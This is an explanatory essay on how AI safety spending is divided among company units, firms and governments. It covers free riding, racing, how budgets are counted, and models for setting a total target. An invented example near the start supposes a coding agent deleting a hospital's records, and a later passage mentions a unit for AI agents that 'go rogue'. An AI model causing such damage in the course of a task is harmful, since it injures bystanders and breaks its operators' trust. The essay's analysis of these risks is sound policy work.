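# Dividing AI safety spending among units and jurisdictions, and what competition does to the total

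## What AI safety spending is and who decides it

AI safety spending is the money, staff time and computing power used to make artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause harm, or to check that they are safe. Companies, governments, universities and charities provide some of it, and nobody decides the total. Each sets its own budget, often while competing with the others to build the same technology or to attract the firms that build it. Dividing the spending well requires knowing where additional spending would do the most good and how the other contributors would react to it.

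In an invented example, a company trains one large AI model, the base model, and has two units, divisions with their own budgets, that sell products running on it. One unit sells a customer-service chatbot, and the other sells a coding agent, which writes and runs software with little supervision. The company operates in two countries, one large and one small. Four people hold budgets that could pay for safety: the heads of the two units and the minister responsible for AI in each country. The chatbot's head can pay staff to stop it giving bad legal advice. The coding agent's head can pay for tests of whether it damages the systems it works on. Either of them could pay for more safety training of the base model, which would improve both products, and either minister could fund inspectors or university researchers. If the agent deleted a hospital's records in the small country, all four could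 have paid to make that less likely, but each would have had some reason to leave it to another.

Real companies are organized roughly this way. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products with the same underlying model. Fable 5 has safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable model. Mythos 5, which went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, lacks some of those safeguards. Work on the underlying model can change both products, but work on Fable 5's filters doesn't affect Mythos 5.

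The definition leaves out some costs. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, count data curation, testing and research into social effects among the costs of responsible development, and all of these are safety spending. They also count a lost head start, a product that performs worse because it was made safer (their example is a speed limit on self-driving cars) and the revenue lost when a company declines to build a product. These losses need not appear as safety items in any budget. A unit that holds back its coding agent for three months for safety reasons may lose a great deal from the delay without any extra safety spending.

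Safety work is also hard to separate from work that improves the product. A method that makes the coding agent follow instructions more reliably is both safety work and a selling point. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that outsiders can detect and measure computing power fairly well, but have a harder time telling whether a laboratory is using it for safety research or to make models more capable.

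### Research, testing and oversight

Some safety spending goes to research whose results other people can use. It is hard to stop others from using a scientific idea, and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the inputs of safety research from its outputs. The inputs, which include chips, funds and specialists, are scarce, and those who control them can withhold them. The output is knowledge, such as a technique for interpreting what happens inside a model, and it tends to spread through the field even where intellectual property law slows it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that basic research needs large sums before it produces any results. A payer who bears the whole cost and keeps a fraction of the benefit will usually buy too little. Not all safety knowledge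 spreads, because a government may keep a safety tool secret if the same tool would help a rival country build stronger systems.

Testing and safeguards for a single system are a separate kind of spending. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers; training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests; and filters that screen a system's inputs and outputs, which use extra computing power. Most of this protects the payer and the payer's customers. A unit that tests its chatbot avoids embarrassment, fines and lawsuits over it. Outsiders whom the product could have hurt also benefit, as the hospital's patients would have.

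Whether a safeguard helps one product or many depends on where in the chain someone installs it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms. Safety training by the provider benefits every firm, and training by one firm benefits that firm alone. Each firm's effective quantity of safety data is

*k* + (*n* + 1)^*ρ*

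where *k* is the number of training examples the firm collects itself, *n* is the number the provider collects, and *ρ* discounts the provider's examples because a firm's own examples fit its task better. Put the two product units in place of the firms and suppose there is money for 99 examples. If *ρ* is 0.9, spending everything on the base model gives each unit the equivalent of about 63 examples, while dividing the money equally between the units gives each about 50. If *ρ* is 0.5, the base-model option gives each unit only 10. So shared training is the better buy only when it carries over well to particular products. (Tsoy has everyday failures in mind, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and sets catastrophic risks aside.)

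Public oversight consists of the officials, testing offices and reporting systems that governments use to monitor AI. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, places safety and transparency duties on developers of general-purpose models. California's SB 53 requires transparency about safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such a rule can create both public and private spending, because the government pays for the officials and the company pays for the tests and paperwork they require. The benefits can extend beyond the country's own residents. If the large country's inspectors force a repair to the base model, users in the small country get the repair for free, but they gain nothing from a filter that applies only to the large country's domestic traffic. Know-how also spreads only partly across borders. Blomquist and colleagues point out that any country can copy a good procedure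 for responding to incidents, but the experts who can carry it out are scarce.

### Paying for other people's safety

Economists call something a *public good* if it benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry gives the two usual conditions, that one person's use leaves no less for others and that nobody can exclude people who haven't paid. A published test for hidden flaws in the base model meets both, whichever minister paid for it. If using the same test required a licence fee, it would be a *club good*, which many can use at once but only with the owner's permission. Whether something is a public or a club good can change with law and technology, so a funder can sometimes choose which one a piece of research will be.

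An *externality* is an effect on someone outside the transaction. The hospital's patients neither bought nor sold the coding agent, but its mistake harms them. Askell and colleagues give the example of faulty brake parts, recalled by Volkswagen in 2018, that also put pedestrians and other drivers at risk. A company that doesn't pay for such harms has less reason to prevent them.

*Free riding* means spending less because others' spending already protects you. The chatbot's head does it by cutting the budget for base-model training because he expects the coding unit to pay. The encyclopedia's numerical example of a radio station also applies to the two ministers if a joint testing laboratory costs 150 and is worth 100 to each country. If both pay half, each country gains 25. If one pays for everything, it loses 50 and the other gains 100. If neither pays, both get zero. Each minister therefore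 does better by not paying, whatever the other does, because his country gets 100 instead of 25 if the other pays and zero instead of a loss of 50 if the other doesn't. As a result, neither pays and the laboratory never opens, even though its total value of 200 exceeds its cost. That outcome is an *equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no single party gains by changing its own. Both ministers would prefer that both paid, but neither can bring that about alone.

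Not every safety problem works this way. If the laboratory were worth 200 to the large country instead of 100, its minister would pay the full 150 alone, and the small country would benefit without paying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem* treats the two outcomes as separate manifestations of one problem: in one, nobody produces the good, and in the other, some people pay and the rest benefit. Advanced AI involves few developers and a few very large states, so the second outcome is at least possible. The arithmetic also assumes that contributions add up, which isn't true for some risks.

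*Marginal benefit* is what the next unit of spending adds. The first tester the coding unit hires may find a dozen serious faults and the twentieth none, even if the team as a whole was worth its cost. A budget holder deciding whether to hire another tester should consider what that tester is likely to find, and the team's past record is a poor guide to that.

A *race* is competition that rewards arriving before rivals. The coding unit is in one if the first dependable agent on the market will win customers who rarely switch. Racing and free riding are separate mechanisms and can have opposite effects. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. Askell and colleagues concede that an AI company may not gain much from being first.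 If it doesn't, it is under less pressure to cut corners on safety.

### Amount, share and speed

Someone who says competition is bad for AI safety may mean that developers spend less on it, that they give it a smaller share of their resources, or that they move so fast that risk rises whatever they spend. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

Suppose the company has a budget of 100 and spends 10 on safety. A rival appears, excited investors put in more money, and the budget rises to 300, with 15 for safety. The amount spent on safety has risen by half, but the safety share, meaning safety spending as a fraction of total resources, has fallen from 10% to 5%. Whether the company is safer depends on what the 15 has to cover. If the company now has three times as many systems to test, each gets half of what a system got before. If the money goes to research that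 serves all of them equally well, the extra 5 is a gain. Timing matters too. If the coding agent's release moves from twelve months away to four, the testers have a third of the time, even if the yearly budget and the safety share stay the same.

When total resources are fixed, the amount spent on safety and its share of the total rise and fall together. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. Dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed, which reduces both the amount and the share that go to safety. In a growing industry, the amount can rise quickly while the share stays the same. Gan uses a six-month doubling time for computing power, at which a laboratory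 with a constant 5% safety share has twice as much safety computing after half a year.

The wording of promises matters for the same reason. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to the alignment of superintelligent AI. Because the pledge covered only computing power already secured, it fixed an amount that becomes a smaller share of the company's total as that total grows. In 2024 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and co-authors asked for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, so that spending would rise with the budgets.

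*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the clearest version of the claim about speed. In its model, three laboratories compete during a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much computing power to put into making its models more capable. Safety receives 5% of computing power throughout, and total computing power grows at the same rate whatever the laboratories choose, so on any given date a racing laboratory and a slower one spend the same amount on safety. Racing laboratories finish the period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule, a single limit that binds every laboratory equally, they take 69 months, and the probability is 4.1%.

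Time makes the difference because safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower laboratory knows more when it reaches each level of capability. A year of this knowledge multiplies the danger at every later stage by about 0.36. Raising every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25% while the race goes on lowers the probability of catastrophe only to 53.6%. These figures describe a scenario. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. The direction of the result also depends on assumptions. If all the danger comes from the months a powerful system is in use, and none from building a stronger one, slower development can increase the risk by lengthening the exposure.

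*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) has no safety budgets in its model. Two firms choose only how fast to develop, from a full pause to full speed, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what current safety knowledge can handle. Racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can develop. Even complete financial accounts for the two firms would not reveal this danger, because it comes from their speed.

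### Who can order a split

The two ministers' laboratory would open if someone could fine a country 80 for refusing to pay. A country that refused while the other paid would then get 20, less than the 25 it would get by joining in. If both refused, each would lose 80, more than the 50 a country loses by paying alone. Thomas Hobbes proposed this kind of solution to the problem of civil peace in 1651, with a sovereign strong enough to make cooperation worthwhile for each person. The largest difference between dividing a safety budget inside a company and dividing it between countries is whether such a superior exists.

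The two product units share a chief executive, who can move ten engineers from the chatbot to testing the base model without having to make the move profitable for the chatbot's head. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", which the company divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. More for safety means less for one of the other uses, and management can decide which. But the chief executive lacks good information. If each unit's contribution depends on how much it says it gains from base-model training, both heads have a reason to understate the gain. Governments have the same problem when they try to tax people according to how much each person values a public good.

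States in a federation are under a central government with limited power over them. The United States Congress can tax residents of every state and override many state laws, but it cannot simply order California's legislature to fund a testing office. The European Union, a looser arrangement, binds its members through the AI Act, while national parliaments keep control of their own budgets. Rival companies in one country are in a somewhat similar position, because their government can impose the same safety duties on each of them, or the same limit on how fast they develop AI, but does not normally set their budgets.

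Countries have no common authority above them. The large country and the small one can sign an agreement to fund the laboratory, but each has to consent, and nobody can collect the fine of 80 from one that stops paying. Bengio and colleagues note that international coordination also has drawbacks, including long negotiations, less room for national experiments and some loss of sovereignty. Two companies with headquarters in different countries likewise have no common authority above them. Either government can slow its own company down, but if the prize for arriving first is large, it has to consider the other government's reasons for not doing the same.

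## Counting what companies and governments spend now

Nobody knows how much the world spends on AI safety. A few governments publish budgets for the offices that test AI models, but AI companies have no agreed way of reporting their safety spending. Even estimates for a single government can vary by a factor of five, depending on which programmes they include.

### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute tests powerful models before their release and does its own research. Mint calls it the best-funded agency of its kind in the world. In its research plans, the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), allocated it £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. The often-quoted £66 million is therefore last year's figure, and this year's is 9% lower. DSIT says the later sums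 are enough to maintain the institute's current operations, but warns that actual spending may differ from its plans.

In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million. The announcement, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), gives no period for spending it, although it specifies three years for a smaller grant to an economics institute. If the institute spreads the money evenly over the four years to 2029/30, its budget rises to £90 million a year. Over three years, the budget would be £100 million a year, and if the institute spent all the money in one year, that year's budget would be £180 million.

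The American counterpart is much smaller. It began as the AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The centre received $10 million a year from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

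MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reports that the fiscal 2026 agreement provides $55 million for AI research at the centre's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which "up to" $10 million is for the centre. Members of Congress cite the same sums in the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Fiscal 2027 began in October 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's spending bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), was still a committee draft on 12 November. A separate House bill would give the centre $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

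The British institute's £60 million is about $80 million, eight times the American centre's budget. This uses a rate of about $1.34 to the pound, taken from Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts £120 million to $161 million. AP also gives a ratio of eight, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six. (Dividing 60 by 10 without converting the pounds gives six.) Using NIST's whole $55 million instead gives a ratio of about one and a half, but that comparison is lopsided because the $55 million covers AI measurement science in general, while the £60 million leaves out safety research that other British bodies fund.

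The American centre's spending also benefits outsiders less than it used to. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models. The testing continues at the same cost, but companies and foreign governments can't learn from results they don't see. Comparing annual budgets would not reveal this change.

The available figures for the European Union's AI Office are staff counts, not budgets. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 staff in the unit that evaluates the most powerful models. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report, gives about 145 for the whole office and roughly 35 for oversight of those models. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that at the end of July 2026 the office was adding 38 people to monitor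 AI companies. If each employee costs €150,000 a year in pay and overheads, which is only an assumption, the unit of 36 costs €5.4 million a year and an office of 145 costs about €22 million. Computing power and outside contractors would add to these totals.

Budgets and staff lists can also overstate what an office can do, because a government can approve a post for an expert in testing AI models and then fail to fill it. Dagens PS blames the EU's slow recruitment largely on rigid pay scales that can't compete with private AI salaries. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, described a similar problem to Congress when asked about the American centre.

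Other countries' institutes are harder to compare. Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years for its institute, an average of C$10 million a year. In late 2025 Australia committed A$29.9 million to setting one up. Japan, South Korea and Singapore placed their institutes inside larger organizations, and India spread its institute's work across several universities and research bodies. An annual figure for any of these four would have to come from its hosts' accounts.

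### The Alignment Project

Companies, governments and charities fund some safety research jointly. The UK institute leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making advanced AI systems act as their developers intend. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* puts the fund at £27 million for about 60 projects, or about £450,000 each. The backers include companies (OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services), charitable funders such as Schmidt Sciences, Australia's AI safety institute, and two British public research funders, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

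Suppose one of the companies gives £1 million, which the UK institute passes on to a university. The company can report £1 million of safety spending, the institute can report a £1 million grant, and the university can report £1 million of safety research. Anyone who adds up the three reports gets £3 million. An analyst can avoid this by counting all money at its origin or all money at its final destination. Counting at the origin suits a question about free riding because it identifies who pays, while counting at the destination is better for finding out which research gets done.

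The institute's £60 million excludes safety research that UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency fund from their own lines in DSIT's plans. Those lines are £9.2 billion for UKRI and £220 million for the agency in 2026/27, and neither total separates safety research from other research. The £27 million is also not directly comparable to an annual budget, because it is a fund for projects of varying length and supports them with access to computing power as well as cash.

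### What companies disclose

Accounting rules require listed companies to report their total research and development expense, but not how much of it went to safety. The percentages that circulate online for particular laboratories have no traceable source. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to safety in 2023, but that promise doesn't show what it actually spent.

Companies publish a good deal about their safety work. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Most such measures remain voluntary. Two companies might commit, in the same words, to testing each new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, but one could meet that commitment with two engineers and a standard set of questions, and the other with forty engineers and several months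 of computing time.

System cards, the reports that companies publish alongside new models, come closer to a record of what was done, but they are a poor guide to who paid for it. Transformer notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the UK's institute found. British taxpayers paid for at least the government's side of that testing, so estimating the companies' spending from the length of the cards would credit them with too much. It would also miss any safety work that the companies chose not to describe.

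The *AI Safety Index*, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, gives AI companies letter grades for their safety practices rather than their spending. A company could earn a good grade cheaply by publishing its policies and protecting whistleblowers, or a poor one despite spending heavily on unpublished research.

Regulators may learn more than the public does. AP reports that the European Commission can interview AI companies' staff during investigations under the AI Act. An investigator could ask how many people work on safety and how much computing power they have. But giving those answers to an investigator would not make them public, and for now there is no reliable company figure to compare with the UK institute's £60 million.

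### How the same money becomes different totals

Mixing annual and multi-year sums is the simplest error. Mint wrote that the UK institute got £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. In DSIT's plans, the £240 million covers four years at £60 million a year, starting in April 2026. A reader who added the two figures as money for 2025 would get £306 million, more than four times what the institute had planned for that year.

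Credits for using AI models complicate the count further. The October 2026 package included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and HM Treasury said that OpenAI and Anthropic would support it with "up to £200 million in AI model credits". The summary of TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’* gives £200 million of investment, but the article gives £100 million plus £200 million of credits. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reports the companies' £200 million without mentioning credits. Depending on the report, a reader could conclude that the laboratory has £100 million, £200 million or £300 million.

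A credit lets the holder use a company's models up to a set value, measured at the company's own prices. Providing that service may cost the company much less than the price, and unused credits cost it nothing. If the cost is 40% of the price and the laboratory uses three quarters of its credits, the companies give up £60 million, though the announced figure is £200 million. If they are short of chips and turn away paying customers to serve the laboratory, they also lose those sales. The laboratory receives services with a list price of £150 million, which is a fair measure of their value only if it would have bought them with cash.

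Safety's share of spending also depends on what is labelled safety. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the trade association techUK, counts more than £415 million for "AI security" in an AI package of over £700 million. That includes £120 million for the AI Security Institute, £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for a National Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The last three programmes may prevent serious harm, including harm that criminals do with the help of AI, but they mostly use AI to defend other things and don't make AI systems safer or check that they are safe. Safety is about 17% of the package if only the institute is counted, and about 59% if everything under techUK's heading is.

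A heading can also omit relevant spending. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. techUK's list doesn't include the unit, although it is closer to AI safety than most of what techUK counts. The same article mentions £154 million for cyber defences, which may already include the £60 million for the Cyber Shield and the £70 million for the infrastructure centre, so adding all three could count £130 million twice.

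Governments can also present existing money as new spending. techUK considers the AI security money in the Budget to be new but says the government repackaged existing money for quantum technology. Companies can relabel staff in a similar way. If a company moves forty engineers who improve its chatbot's accuracy into a department called "safety", its reported safety staff grows by forty even though their work hasn't changed. If the company later moved them back, it would appear to have cut its safety staff.

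### One company at 3% and at 15%

The table uses invented amounts for the company with the chatbot and the coding agent, which we assume spends $1 billion in a year. The narrow count includes only work that is clearly safety. The wide count adds everything the company might describe as safety in its publicity, and the last column applies the definition of safety spending to each item.

| Item ($ million) | Narrow count | Wide count | By the definition |
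|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries of safety researchers | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Computing power for safety research | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Outside testers | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Filters on the two products | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Training the base model to follow instructions | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| Staff who handle payment fraud and stolen accounts | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Model credits for university safety researchers | 0 | 15 | 4 |
| Total | 30 | 150 | 69 |
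| Safety share of $1 billion | 3% | 15% | 6.9% |

The filters count in full because their purpose is to stop harmful outputs, even though they also protect the company's reputation. The fraud staff don't count because they pursue human thieves, and the AI systems would be no more dangerous without that staff. The table's figure for the credits is based on the assumptions that researchers used $10 million of the $15 million and that serving them cost the company 40% of the list price.

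Training the base model to follow instructions is the largest item and the hardest to divide. The same spending makes the model safer and easier to sell, and no method of dividing such a joint cost is uniquely correct. The table counts only the extra cost of safety. If the company could have built an equally saleable model for $50 million, the other $10 million of the $60 million it spent went to safety. Only someone inside the company could estimate the $50 million, and even they would be partly guessing. Counting the whole $60 million would raise the last column's share from 6.9% to 11.9%, and counting none of it would lower it to 5.9%.

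The company could report 3% one year and 15% the next by switching from the narrow count to the wide one, without hiring anyone or running any more tests. It could also raise the percentage by choosing a smaller denominator. If half of the $1 billion is research and development, and the company divides by that half alone, the narrow count becomes 6% and the wide count 30%.

### Making a comparable count

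Someone who wants to compare several companies or governments can remove most of these differences by treating every budget in the same way.

1. Fix the definition before looking at any figures, and write down a rule for mixed work. The rule might be to count the extra cost of safety, as in the table, or to list mixed work separately and leave it out of the total. Either is workable if it applies to everyone. Choose at the same time whether to count money at its origin or at its destination.

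2. Separate the kinds of spending. Research that others can use, testing and safeguards for particular products, and public oversight should each have a line of their own. Programmes that use AI to defend against other threats, such as the Cyber Shield, belong in a separate list.

3. Convert everything into money for one year. Divide a multi-year grant by its years, and if nobody has announced the period, give a range. Value credits at what they cost the provider when the question is how much it contributed. Computing power needs a price per chip-hour, the use of one chip for one hour, and the price affects the share as well as the amount. Suppose safety takes $20 million of a company's $200 million in other costs, and 10 million of its 400 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, safety costs $40 million out of $1 billion, or 4%. At $5, it costs $70 million out of $2.2 billion, or 3.2%.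 Use one price for all the companies and publish the chip-hours too, so that readers can substitute their own.

4. Report the amount and the share together, since one can rise while the other falls, and name the denominator. For the company in the table, the entry would be $69 million, or 6.9% of total spending, with $26 million for research (including the university credits) and $43 million for testing and safeguards.

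## Setting a target for the total

To judge whether current spending is the right amount, one has to estimate how much risk more money would remove and what removing it is worth. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) does this for the risk that AI kills everyone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He concludes that under most of the assumptions he tried, the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP every year on reducing that risk. Dave Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts that share at more than $310 billion. By comparison, the American government's centre for testing AI models gets $10 million.

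### From the value of a life to a share of GDP

Jones starts from the *value of a statistical life*, which American agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This value comes from what people pay to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Shulman and Thornley write in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that researchers can find such amounts by asking people, or by looking at what people pay for bike helmets and how much extra they earn for dangerous work.

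At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year of American GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over the 10 or 20 years before a disaster might happen, it is roughly 5–10% of income a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

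The $100,000 would be a sensible price only for removing the whole risk, so Jones adds assumptions about what money can achieve. His formula for the risk that remains is equivalent to

*risk* = *δ* × [(1 − *φ*) + *φ*(1 − *ξ*)^*G*]

where *δ* is the risk without any spending, *φ* is the share of it that money could ever remove, *ξ* is the fraction of that removable part that one year's GDP would eliminate, and *G* is total spending measured in years of GDP. In his baseline, *δ* is 1% over the next ten years, and *φ* and *ξ* are both one half. Spending a whole year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

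Jones then looks for the level of spending at which another dollar is worth as much in safety as in ordinary consumption. Jones lowers the value of a life to $7.5 million because the disaster would come at the end of the decade, when a 40-year-old has 30 years left instead of 40. After discounting, that is about 120 times a year's consumption per person. People would pay about 60% of one year's GDP (0.5% × 120) to remove all the removable risk. The model's best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%.

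To allow for uncertainty, Jones solved the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random from ranges he chose. The risk without spending ranged from 0 to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 100%, *ξ* from 0 to 99%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until disaster from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs, which is what "most scenarios" refers to, and zero in 33%.

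He also changed the baseline assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption | Baseline | Changed to | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | – | – | 15.8 |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 20% | 5.9 |
| Part of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates | 50% | 20% | 7.2 |
| Risk without spending | 1% | 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million | 8.3 |
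| Years until disaster | 10 | 20 | 10.2 |
| Future generations counted | none | one | 29.5 |

Counting one future generation raises the best amount of spending most, and assuming a smaller removable share of the risk lowers it most. The smaller share has the largest effect among the reductions partly because Jones cut it by more than half. The formula multiplies the share by the risk and by the value of a life, so cutting any of the three by the same percentage has the same effect. But the two assumptions about what spending can achieve have the least evidence behind them, and the best amount falls quickly as they become more pessimistic. In Jones's model, it reaches zero if spending can remove less than about 12% of the risk, or if spending a year's GDP eliminates less than about 15% of the removable part.

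The percentages also look too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP, yet people in the same baseline would pay only 60% of a year's GDP to remove all the removable risk. The model appears to weigh the benefit of ten years' spending against the cost of one year's. Counting all ten years' cost has the same effect on optimal spending as dividing the risk by ten. The optimal amount at a 1% risk is then zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only at a risk of about 2.4%. The simulations use the same formula, so the correction would also lower their 65% figure.

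Even with the full cost counted, a higher risk would justify spending on the scale of Jones's large estimates. The best amount is 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 5%, and 15.8% at a risk of 10%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but the survey asked about future AI generally, not about the next ten years. So someone who expects a risk of that size within a decade can argue for spending several percent of GDP, but the 1% risk that Jones presents as cautious doesn't support spending that much.

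### How much risk a dollar removes

The main objection to Jones's calculation is that nobody knows how much risk a dollar removes. One commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) makes this point and adds that spending $100 billion a year might be more dangerous than spending nothing, since many people who work on reducing AI risk accuse one another of increasing it.

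The economist Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, notes that the costs of fighting Covid were well defined, while it is less clear what an investment against AI catastrophe would involve. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops, so it is hard to separate safety spending from building less AI. Joshua Gans, another economist, argues in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI's improvement dramatically. If he is right, most of the cost would be delayed products and lost income, and a large safety budget would do little to reduce the risk.

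Jones accepts that he can't name the exact figure, but he told Gilson that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". He makes the same point more formally in his simulations, which include cases in which money achieves almost nothing. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) also gives a more modest target of a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, which he considers easy to justify. When ten years of costs are counted and his other baseline assumptions are kept, even that amount is justified only if the risk is at least about 2.4%.

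The reply addresses uncertainty about the size of the benefit better than it addresses the commenter's worry about harm. Every simulated value of *ξ* is zero or higher, so spending never increases the risk in the simulation. But the case for spending more than today depends on the next few projects, which can be examined individually, and not on what the three-hundred-billionth dollar would achieve.

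Shulman and Thornley start with a list of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They judge that the whole package would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, discounted at 7% a year for ten years, those lives are worth $646 billion, more than the package costs. The 0.1 points is also a judgment, but a smaller reduction would still justify the cost. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package, or about $1 billion a year, which is less than a three-hundredth of Jones's 1% of GDP. Much of that gap exists because Shulman and Thornley add up the cost of specific measures, whereas Jones assumes that there are useful ways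 to spend far larger sums.

### Fixed fractions and ceilings

Setting the target as a fixed fraction of the budget avoids the need to estimate the risk. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, so that safety funding is comparable to funding for AI capabilities. It also cites an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. Its list of research topics includes interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, but also defences against criminals who use AI, so the list is broader than safety spending as defined here.

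If the company with the chatbot and the coding agent spends half of its $1 billion budget on research and development, the proposal would require it to spend $167 million on safety, more than twice the $69 million it spends now. Once everyone has agreed on what counts, an auditor could check compliance from the accounts, and nobody would have to agree on the probability of disaster.

The rule isn't tied to what the money buys. A third may be far too much for a company that makes a spelling checker and too little for one that trains the most powerful models. If a developer finds a way to build equally dangerous models for half the money, it can halve its safety spending too and still follow the rule.

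A fixed share also doesn't specify what the safety work should displace. In another of Gan's models, a laboratory can take the extra computing power from capability research, which slows that research and gives safety knowledge more time, or from customers, which leaves the pace unchanged. Two laboratories that have raised their safety share to the same level can therefore face different risks. A constant share also doesn't put extra effort at the start, when there is the most danger left for new knowledge to reduce. Gan does find some support for simple rules. Among the constant shares tested, committing to one before knowing how well safety research works loses little, unless the safety work also makes models more capable.

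Information security has a rule of thumb that does depend on the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, an organization should spend no more than about 37% of the loss it would expect without protection, and often far less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this rule to controls on AI agents. If the coding unit expects its agent to cause $30 million of damage a year without controls, it should spend at most about $11 million a year on them. A budget well below this ceiling may still be too large. The ceiling also depends on whose losses the unit counts. If customers and bystanders would bear $20 million of the damage and the unit ignores their losses, its ceiling falls to about $3.7 million.

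### Why separate budgets fall short

Jones's model has a single decision maker who pays for all the safety spending and gets all the benefit. Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points out that Jones doesn't say who this decision maker would be. If national governments do the spending, each pays the full cost of its own programme while other countries share the benefit.

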